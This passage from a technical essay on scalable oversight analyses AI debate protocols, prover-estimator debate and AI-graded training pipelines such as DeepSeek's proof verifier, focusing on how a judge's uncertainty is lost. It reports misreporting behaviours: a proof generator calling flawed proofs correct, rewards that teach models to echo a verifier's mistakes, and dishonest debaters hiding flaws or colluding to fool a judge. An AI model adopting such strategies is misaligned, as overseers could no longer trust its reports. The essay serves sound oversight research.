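which is highest when π is 1. The solver should therefore learn to give the first answer every time, as it would if the credences were 0.99 and 0.01. The reward contained the judge's doubt, but the best policy for earning it does not.

The share of votes is still useful for choosing between answers. If the judge's credences in three answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a fixed threshold of 0.5 rejects all three and gives the solver no reason to prefer any of them. Votes cast in proportion to credence favor the first answer, so the solver can learn that it is the most likely of the three, but not that it is probably wrong.

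### How well calibrated judges are after a debate

The result of a debate that passed on the judge's credence would only be as good as that credence. Early evidence from human judges was encouraging. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), Julian Michael described a 2023 experiment in which his team hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about long stories they had not read, after hearing either a debate or a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. They were more accurate and better calibrated after debates. Michael also reported that human judges in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which used AI debaters, were at least not overconfident.

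Later studies found overconfidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical views.

| Format | Accuracy before and after | Brier score before and after |
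|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.272 → 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% → 60.0% | 0.266 → 0.335 |

Debate improved both measures, and the adviser worsened both. Reporting 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. People scored slightly worse than that before both kinds of session, and only debate made their score better than 0.25. But they remained overconfident after debates, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Someone with the same accuracy who reported 70% confidence every time would have scored 0.21, better than the 0.231 people scored after debates.

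Hearing both sides does not always improve people's Brier scores. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with the help of a language model that was right three times out of four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong, but their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. The researchers' explanation is that the other half usually deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. That group's advantage might disappear with a less reliable model, so a good score here is weak evidence that people could judge the arguments.

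Judges' stated confidence can be useful even when they are overconfident, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 human participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, and did not improve among those who had a single adviser. The researchers pooled the people who judged a debate alone with others who later discussed it in groups, and sorted their judgments by the confidence they reported right after the debate. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were 27.6% of the total. If that scale is read as a probability, the most confident people were overconfident by at least ten points, but their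 judgments were still much more reliable than average. Yes-or-no verdicts would have given every judgment equal weight.

There is less evidence about AI judges, since most studies score only their verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, where judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than after hearing only the solver. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judge also had to state a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00, but the main results do not include a score for it.

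Passing on a judge's confidence can make an error look more certain. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' summary of their study, describes a program that failed when its input was zero. The critic correctly pointed this out, but the judge wrongly claimed that the program contained a special case for zero and rejected the objection with high confidence.

Allowing debaters to change their minds creates another problem, because the debaters can end up deciding the verdict. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 620 expert-level questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In ordinary debates, where neither model could switch, weaker AI judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time. When the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers,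 the figure rose to 62.1%. They agreed in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted at least 99.5% of these agreements, although its final answers were right only about 62% of the time.

The debaters' stated confidence gave little warning when they agreed on a wrong answer. Each model rated its confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Brier scores were about 0.1 when a model kept or moved to the right answer, and about 0.5 when it kept or moved to the wrong one. The researchers interpret this as good calibration in the first case and poor calibration in the second. But a model that always rated its confidence as high would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. One debater, GLM-4.6, had scores close to these, at about 0.07 and 0.54, so it seems to have been nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right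 ones.

### When a right verdict is enough

A supporter of debate could reply that its purpose is to make the verdict right, which would leave little doubt to pass on. Rounding a calibrated judge's 0.6 up to "yes" adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score, but if good arguments first move the judge to 0.99, rounding adds only 0.0001. Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, debate with optimal play lets a judge limited to fast computations settle any question in PSPACE, a very broad class of problems, whereas the same judge without debate can settle only questions in NP, those for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check.

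The experiment at Google DeepMind also offers some support. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, debate with one critique became less reliable. Letting the solver rebut the critique brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

The reply works when the debaters can find the decisive evidence and the judge can recognize it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that a win counts as evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Kenton and colleagues add that both debaters must try as hard as they can to win, so the method would fail if the two systems cooperated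 to fool the judge.

So far, debates have left a great deal of doubt. In the two studies that compared human judges' accuracy before and after a debate, 57.6% and 70.1% of final verdicts were right. Even at its peak, the solver trained with debate got a quarter of new problems wrong.

For some questions, better debaters could not bring the judge close to certainty. Suppose all the available evidence justifies a credence of 0.6 that a drug will succeed in its next trial. After a perfect debate, the judge would have seen that evidence and would hold a credence of 0.6, so a verdict of "yes" would still hide the doubt. A mathematics problem is different because it already contains the information needed to settle it, so enough reasoning could in principle bring the judge close to certainty.

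The doubt left by a credence of 0.99 still matters when a later decision combines many verdicts, as in the ten-step proof. If a plan depends on a hundred independent answers, each with a credence of 0.99, the chance that all of them are right is 37%.

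## How can a debate pass probabilities from round to round?

A debater can defend a false claim by splitting it into many parts, only one of which is wrong, so that even an opponent who knows the claim is false can't tell which part it is. The opponent can only give each part a small chance of being false. These chances add up, but if the debate rounds each one down to zero, every part passes, and so does the false claim. The rules of prover-estimator debate keep the small chances by having one side state probabilities, which carry over from each round to the next.

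### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered such obfuscated arguments when people debated physics problems, but their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by dividing the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges and asserting, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. One of the ten assertions must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one, round after round, could factor the number.

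In a debate that follows one branch of the argument at a time, the opponent has to guess which assertion is false, and it guesses correctly 10% of the time. If the dishonest debater splits each false assertion in the same way, the opponent picks the false one in all three of the first three rounds only 0.1% of the time.

A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct less conspicuous ones. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would support its answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then repeats the step. In their example from formal logic, two levels of splitting leave four statements, and ten levels would leave 1,024. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

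Honest and dishonest arguments can look much the same to the judge. In one set of physics arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement over a final statement was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano had already let debaters state probabilities conditional on earlier answers, and had scored those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. The problem remained, so stating probabilities is not enough by itself.

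One idea was to test whether the dishonest debater can solve the sub-problems it creates. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how the opponent could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the product. If the copy claims that the product has no factors in the relevant range, the opponent can easily refute it. But this works only if the opponent can produce convincing test problems together with their answers, which it can't do for some problems based on cryptographic functions.

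### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits it into sub-claims. The estimator gives probabilities, and the prover then has to find an error in them. If neither side can locate the flaw in an argument, the estimator wins. In the revised version of July 2026, a debate has these steps:

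1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states its credence that the right answer is yes.
2. A trusted source of randomness draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. The prover gets a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover bets that the estimator's credence is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into sub-claims. A rule fixed in advance, such as "true if most of the sub-claims are true", turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim.
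4. The estimator states a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
5. The random source draws one combination from this distribution, and the rule turns it into a 1 or a 0 for the claim. The prover then receives

 stake × bet × (drawn answer − earlier credence),

 where the bet is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
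6. The prover picks one sub-claim. The debate returns to step 3 with that sub-claim, and the estimator's credence in it becomes the earlier credence.
7. After a fixed number of splits, the prover bets once more and a human judges the last sub-claim. The human's verdict, 1 or 0, takes the place of the drawn answer in the formula.

The draws in steps 2 and 5 preserve doubt. Suppose the estimator has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, and its distribution over the sub-claims also implies 0.6. A prover that bets "too low" wins 0.4 of the stake 60% of the time and loses 0.6 of it 40% of the time, which averages zero. If the distribution implied 0.9 instead, the average gain would be 0.3 of the stake, which is the size of the inconsistency. In the first case, if the rules rounded 0.6 up to 1, the prover would gain 0.4 of the stake every time, even though the estimator had not contradicted itself. The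 estimator could stop these losses only by claiming certainty from the start.

The revision corrects an error in the original and changes how the estimator reports its uncertainty. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the original, in which the estimator gave a probability for each sub-claim that could depend on whether earlier sub-claims were true. The revised estimator gives the whole distribution at once.

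### Ten sub-claims with one hidden flaw

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The estimator can run the quick test, so it gives this claim a credence of 0, and the prover gets no opening reward. The prover then picks ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the smallest factor and asserts that none of them contains it.

Exactly one of the ten assertions is false, but the estimator has no information about which one, so it gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten combinations with a single false assertion. Its credence in each assertion is therefore 0.9, but every combination it draws contains a false assertion. The drawn answer is always 0, which matches the earlier credence, so the prover gains nothing whatever it bets.

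Two simpler ways of reporting the same doubt would have let the prover win. Rounding each 0.9 to "true" would pass all ten assertions, so a bet of "too low" would earn the full stake. Drawing the ten answers independently would make all ten true 35% of the time, so the same bet would earn 0.35 of the stake on average.

The prover now picks one assertion to continue with. It can't tell where the factor is either, so nine times in ten it picks a true assertion, and the estimator's credence is off by 1/10. Suppose the prover then splits the assertion's range into ten narrower ones. The estimator gives each of these a 1/100 chance of containing the factor, so if the assertion was true, the estimator's error is now at most 1/100. A bet that the estimator's credence is too low usually wins this small amount but loses nearly the whole stake in the rare case that the factor is there, so it breaks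 even on average.

### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

An estimator could also respond to a correct argument by claiming that it contains one flaw somewhere. To make this a losing strategy, the stakes grow from round to round, and the prover's argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't affect the conclusion much. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ is better.

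Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Suppose 400 of 600 studies are favorable. Overturning the majority takes about 100 flawed studies among the 400. If those 100 were chosen at random, each favorable study would have a 1/4 chance of being flawed, and the conclusion would certainly be false. An error of 1/4 per study can therefore cause an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is 4. A correct proof with ten steps has a ρ of 10, because one false step, equally likely to be any of the ten, is enough to overturn it.

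Each stake is ρ times as large as the one before, and the last stake, on the human's verdict, is 1. The table shows the stakes for ρ = 4 and three splits. It also shows what happens to an estimator that starts with a credence of 0 when the right answer is yes, and then tries to remain consistent.

| Stage | Stake | Estimator's smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/256 | 1 |
| First split | 1/64 | 1/4 |
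| Second split | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Human verdict | 1 | Still 1/64, which the estimator now pays |

The estimator avoids giving the prover the opening reward of 1/256 by starting at 0. But stability forces it to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some sub-claim, then by at least 1/16, then by at least 1/64. An honest prover that knows the answers chooses the sub-claim with the largest error each time, and when the human says yes, the estimator loses four times the reward it avoided.

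The same stakes work less well for a correct ten-step proof. The estimator starts with a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the ten steps is false, which leaves an error of only 1/10. After two more splits into ten, the error is 1/1,000. The penalty from the human's yes is now smaller than the 1/256 the estimator saved, so it does better by lying. Setting ρ to 10 removes this incentive, but it shrinks the opening reward to 1/10,000 and makes the debate no more efficient than checking final steps at random.

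Two approaches could partly avoid this problem. A prover could support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and let the majority decide, which makes the argument more stable. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that by other means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and save debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

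### What the theorems guarantee and what they cost

The main theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, covers a prover that can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable argument. If it is honest, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of splits. The second, soundness, states that for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

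(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, a fully honest prover gets at least 1/256, while one that is right on 70% of questions gets at most 0.7/256 + η.

Soundness does not require stability. A right answer may go unrewarded if the argument for it is unstable, but instability can't make wrong answers advantageous on average. The average is over questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right result on each one.

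The estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η², where q is the number of sub-claims in each split and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) appears because the estimator has to represent the probability of every combination. It is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. An argument that relies on the majority of 600 studies is stable, but putting all 600 in a single split would make the estimator impractically large.

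The proof also doesn't supply a training method. It builds the estimator by gradient descent, but each step needs the true answers, which are unavailable for the questions debate is meant to settle. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists and how large it has to be, but not whether training would find it.

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), avoids the exponential growth by having the prover answer each sub-claim yes or no instead of giving credences. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers and wins immediately if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. This repeats until a human judges the last one. If the prover's claim is false, each pick lands on a false answer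 with probability at least 1/ρ. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and about 290 debates expose it with 99% probability.

This protocol handles the same class of problems, and its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human for verdicts. A debate can therefore catch obfuscated arguments without passing on any credences about the sub-claims, but its verdict then doesn't show how uncertain the answer is.

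### Barnes's reservations and a first experiment

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions. She said a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting long, correct arguments. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving agreed and called for more experiments with people. Jacob Pfau replied that the result should still matter to anyone who had not realized that the problem affects only completeness.

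The ten-step proof supports Barnes's objection that the original definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. The revised definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each split, but the reward for a conjunctive argument is still tiny.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving answered that the method needs an estimator with the same knowledge as the prover, such as another copy of the same model. A stronger or very different prover could steer the debate toward errors that the estimator can't anticipate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) criticizes debate in general for assuming two equally able models, one of them truthful, and develops proofs that need only one model.

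Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first full training experiment with prover-estimator debate. Small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debated questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score against the larger models' verdicts, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

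Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's credences were near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage. The prover hardly changed during training, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

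Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws. Their estimator learned directly from labeled sub-claims, whereas in the protocol it would learn from losing bets. The experiment shows that these models could not perform their roles in the protocol, which leaves open whether the incentives would work on models that can.

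### How much doubt survives

Between rounds, the bets push the estimator toward calibration. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.9 to final sub-claims of a certain kind, and the human accepts only 80% of them. A prover that notices this can bet "too high" and gain 0.1 of the stake on average. The gain disappears only when the credence matches the rate at which the human accepts those sub-claims.

This calibrates the estimator against the human's verdicts. The theorem models the human as a function that always returns the same 1 or 0 for a given question. The proofs in the appendices keep this assumption, so every sub-claim has one correct answer, and an honest prover bets "too low" whenever that answer is yes, even against a credence of 0.99.

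A human's own doubt therefore never enters the debate. If the human has a credence of 0.6 in the final sub-claim and says yes, the estimator learns to state 1, like any other model trained on verdicts. If the original question depends only on that sub-claim, every earlier credence must also be 1 to be consistent, so the debate's answer to the original question is overconfident too. The only uncertainty that remains is about what the human would say, such as uncertainty about which range contains a factor.

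The prover's answer also loses the uncertainty, because it is a single yes or no. Like the solver rewarded with a share of votes, the prover does best by always giving the more likely answer, whether the estimator's opening credence is 0.6 or 0.99. That credence contains the missing information, and a developer could show it to users next to the answer. But the theorems are about how often the prover's answer is right, and they don't require anyone to keep the credence.

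### When human judgments are random

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), studied debates in which human judgments vary. The first debater carries out a plan step by step and writes out the whole argument. This avoids obfuscation because the human could check every step, but it is impractical if the full argument is too long to write.

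When a step depends on human judgment, the first debater states the probability that a person would say yes. Each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the step counts as a yes if the result is no greater than the stated probability. Neither debater can bias the draw, because the result is random as long as one of them picks randomly. If the second debater thinks a stated probability is wrong, it can stop the debate, and the judge then polls human raters about that step.

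One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which has to leave out studies with clear flaws. The first debater might state a probability of 3/4 that a rater would call a particular study flawed. If the second debater objects, the first wins if close to three-quarters of the raters agree that the study is flawed. If the second debater doesn't object, the debate drops the study with a probability of 3/4. Over many runs, the raters' disagreement about individual studies shows up as variation in the final answer.

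The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least three-fifths of debates, but only on questions where the plan, carried out with real human judgments, would give the same answer more than two-thirds of the time. It doesn't cover a plan that would give a yes 60% of the time. Even when the theorem applies, each debate produces only a single yes-or-no verdict.

Small errors in many stated probabilities can also add up. The theorem therefore assumes a number K such that shifting every human probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of ratings needed to settle an objection grows with K². With the paper's constants, an objection takes about 20 million ratings even when K is 1, though a version of the proof that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

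Moreover, the debater has to predict the raters' answers, not whether the study is flawed. The protocol therefore preserves disagreement among raters, but not doubt that they all share. If every rater is unsure but says yes, the right probability for the debater to state is 1.

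## What do pipelines in which AI grades AI do with the grader's doubt?

Debate is still mostly a research method, but developers already train released models on grades from other models. Doubt can disappear from such a pipeline when the grader settles on a grade, and again when developers choose which grades to train on.

### Constitutional AI and the effect of written reasoning

*Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, describes an early pipeline that tried to keep the grader's doubt. The researchers found that rounding the feedback model's probabilities to 0 and 1 before training the preference model on them gave much worse results. They suspected that the unrounded probabilities worked better because they were fairly well calibrated, at least against comparisons in which the researchers had marked the better response themselves.

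They then had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. This helped large models pick the right response, but it pushed their probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually ended by naming the preferred option. Once the text states that response A is less harmful, "A" is almost the only consistent way to continue, even if the decision was close.

The doubt now shows up in which argument the model writes from one attempt to the next. Suppose it argues for A in 70% of attempts and for B in 30%, and then gives a 99% probability to whichever answer it argued for. Its overall probability of choosing A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but any single attempt gives A a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. If the 70% matches the model's credence in A, each attempt is close to a verdict sampled from that credence, and a preference model trained on many similar comparisons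 can still learn a probability of about 0.7. But if a model with a credence of 0.7 argues for A in 98% of attempts, the preference model learns 0.97.

Averaging several attempts per comparison would have produced graded labels again. The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, which took less computation. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% improved results further, so the main experiments used the narrower range. Without clamping, the chatbots learned to give more extreme responses.

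Clamping may have helped because it shrinks the score differences that a preference model learns. In the usual design, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log odds that the first is better, so a label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 and a label of 0.6 to only 0.4. A chatbot trained on the resulting scores earns much less extra reward for pushing a response to the extreme.

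Clamping limits confidence but does not restore calibration. Suppose the feedback model's choice is right 95% of the time in one kind of comparison and 60% of the time in another, and its written reasoning sounds certain in both. Clamping gives every chosen response 0.6, which is correct for the second kind and 35 percentage points too low for the first. The method never checks the 0.6 against how often the choice is right. The improvement may also have come from a change in the relative weight of the training data rather than from more realistic labels. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and moving the AI labels for harmlessness closer to 0.5 gave those human labels more relative weight.

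### The chain behind DeepSeek's proof writer

DeepSeek's chain for mathematical proofs, built three years later, is longer, and every grade in it is 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues started from 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians graded a sample of AI-written proofs and the verifier's analyses of such proofs. Their grades of the analyses became the meta-verifier's training data.

| Model in training | What earns reward | Who supplies the grade |
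|---|---|---|
| Meta-verifier | Matching the grade for the quality of an analysis | Mathematicians |
| Verifier | Matching the grade for a proof, multiplied by the quality of its own analysis | Mathematicians, and later automatic labels; the meta-verifier for quality |
| Proof generator | A high grade for its proof, and a correct prediction of that grade | The verifier |

The generator has to predict its own grade because of a fault that Shao and colleagues noticed. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it end each proof with an analysis and a score for itself. Provided the format is right, its reward is

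0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality of the self-analysis,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the score the generator gave itself. The target for the generator's confidence is thus literally a later judge's coarse verdict.

This reward favors reporting flaws that the verifier will also find. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that scored itself 0 can earn 0.24, while one that scored itself 1 earns nothing. But if the generator detects a fatal error that the verifier misses, the verifier gives the proof a 1. The generator can then earn the full reward of 1 by scoring itself 1, but only 0.76 by reporting the error and scoring itself 0. The generator therefore learns to predict what the verifier will find, even when the verifier is wrong.

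### Why the reward favors the median

The term 1 − |s′ − s| also appears in the verifier's own reward, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the verifier's. Let p₀, p½ and p₁ be the probabilities that the verifier gives to the three possible scores. Its expected reward is

- p₀ + ½p½ for reporting 0,
- ½ + ½p½ for reporting 0.5,
- p₁ + ½p½ for reporting 1.

Reporting 1 is therefore best when p₁ is above one half, reporting 0 is best when p₀ is above one half, and reporting 0.5 is best otherwise. The best report is the median, or middle value, of the distribution, and it doesn't depend on how far p₁ or p₀ is above one half.

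A squared penalty can lead to a different report. The table shows the expected reward for a verifier that assigns probability 0.55 to a 1 and 0.45 to a 0.

| Reward | Report 0 | Report 0.5 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the absolute gap | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 minus the squared gap | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The absolute gap favors reporting 1, while the squared penalty favors 0.5, the available score closest to the mean of 0.55. But 0.5 would then stand both for a proof with small faults and for one that is either perfect or worthless. For the generator to distinguish these cases, the verifier would have to report its certainty separately from its grade.

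Multiplying by the quality of the analysis makes it harder still to express doubt. The meta-verifier checks whether the flaws that the verifier names exist and whether they justify the score. A verifier that suspects a fatal error but can't locate it would have to invent a flaw to support a low score. Suppose it expects a score of 0 with probability 0.55 and a score of 1 with probability 0.45, and that an invented flaw gets an average quality grade of 0.5. Reporting 0 then earns 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 on average. Reporting 1 earns 0.45 if an analysis that names no flaws gets full marks for quality, so the verifier does better by passing a proof that it thinks is probably wrong. The multiplier discourages invented flaws, but in this example it also discourages the verifier from reporting a justified suspicion.

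The published results don't show whether the trained models behave this way. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of its scores unchanged. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier gave each score, or what share of the proofs with each score were correct. The generator already tended to call flawed proofs correct before they rewarded self-assessment, so that reward can't have caused the tendency, even though it resembles the predicted overconfidence.

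After training, the generator's scores for its own proofs were informative. It made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the attempts it scored highest were considerably better than the average attempt. However, the final verifier graded the attempts, so this is evidence that the generator predicts the verifier well. The result also concerns only ranking, and a generator that rounds every 0.55 up to 1 can still rank its proofs usefully. To test the median effect directly, mathematicians could count how many of the proofs that the generator scored as 1 are correct.

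### What happens to the unclear cases

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and mathematicians needed more time to grade each proof. DeepSeek automated the labels in three stages:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses it m times, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
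3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or out of the data.

In the last two rounds, which used no mathematicians, unclear proofs could only drop out.

Suppose n is 8, k is 3, the analyses are independent, and every confirmed flaw is fatal. The table compares three kinds of proof, which differ in how likely a single analysis is to report a confirmed flaw.

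| Chance of a confirmed flaw per analysis | Labeled 1 | Dropped | Labeled 0 | Share labeled 0 among the proofs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 63% | 20% | 55% |
| 40% | 2% | 30% | 68% | 98% |

The last column rises much more steeply than the first. A model that learns to predict the labels will give a 98% chance that a proof of the third kind is flawed, although only 40% of single analyses found a confirmed flaw. The procedure also drops the second kind of proof most often, so the model sees the fewest examples of the hardest cases to decide.

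This can improve the verifier's accuracy. A flaw that 40% of analyses find and the meta-verifier confirms is probably real, so a firm label of 0 teaches the verifier to catch it at the first attempt. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but that agreement covers only the proofs that received labels. If half the dropped proofs were right, a verifier trained on them with correct labels would have learned a credence near 0.5 for similar proofs. Without them, it has to extrapolate from clearer cases, whose labels are nearly all one-sided.

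In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues at Stanford (2026) train a model to decide whether a suggested error really invalidates a solution. For solutions known to be wrong, a model that can see the reference answer judges each suggested error five times. If it calls the error serious at least three times, the researchers keep the error as a positive example; otherwise they discard it. A vote of 3 to 2 therefore produces the same label as a vote of 5 to 0.

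*AdvancedMathBench* takes the opposite approach and sends unclear cases to experts. To train its own verifier, it had a model judge each proof several times and measured how much the verdicts varied. It sent proofs with variable verdicts to people with doctoral training in mathematics and dropped proofs that were trivial to judge. This produced about 2,000 expert annotations.

Keeping only the uncertain cases also distorts the data. Most of the selected proofs contained errors, so a verifier trained on them rejected proofs too often. On 94 proofs held out for testing, the additional annotations raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. The researchers restored the balance with about 1,200 proofs that other models had repaired using the experts' corrections. Acceptance of valid proofs then rose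 to 81.4%, while rejection of flawed ones fell only to 77.0%. Calibration also requires knowing how the proofs were selected. If 70% of the selected proofs are wrong but only 40% of ordinary ones are, a verifier that learns the 70% rate will overestimate how often ordinary proofs are wrong.

### Sixty-four readings of the same proof

DeepSeek uses a graded signal again when it runs the finished model on hard problems. The model first writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof, 4,096 in all. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found flaws. It then writes an improved proof from each pair. The search runs for up to 16 rounds and stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

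With this method, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the others the generator usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

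An average over 64 analyses can take 129 values, compared with three for one analysis, so it can distinguish proofs that would get the same score from a single analysis. But it combines how severe a flaw is with how likely an analysis is to find one. A proof averages 0.75 if half the analyses give it 1 and half give it 0.5, which suggests disagreement over a small omission. It also averages 0.75 if 48 give it 1 and 16 give it 0 for a fatal error. The second proof is much more likely to be worthless, so a developer would do better to keep the whole distribution of scores.

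Passing all 64 checks is strong evidence against some flaws and weak evidence against others. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 only 3.8% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it passes 53% of the time, and if the verifier can't recognize the flaw at all, it always passes. If a search produces 100 proofs with independent flaws, each of which an analysis has a 5% chance of finding, the probability that at least one proof passes every check is 98%. The contest results suggest that flawed proofs rarely passed every check on problems of that level, but a developer can't tell how likely a proof is to be correct just from the fact that it passed 64 checks.

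Nie and colleagues measured how much graded scores help when experts have time to read only a few candidate solutions. They wanted to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing at most 5% of the valid ones. On problems from the Putnam competition, single verdicts from the model gpt-oss-120b rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass everything. When the researchers instead scored each solution by its share of "reject" votes over repeated judgments, they could raise the rejection threshold until they met the limit, and they still rejected 38.4% of the invalid solutions.

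More votes eventually stopped helping, but changing the judge's task helped. When one model suggested specific errors and another checked each of them repeatedly, the system rejected 70.4% of the invalid solutions under the same limit. Training the checker raised this to 89.6%. Nie and colleagues explicitly do not address calibration. Their score ranks the solutions, and they recommend setting the threshold from a small sample with known answers.

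### How DeepSeek and Moonshot judged answers in 2026

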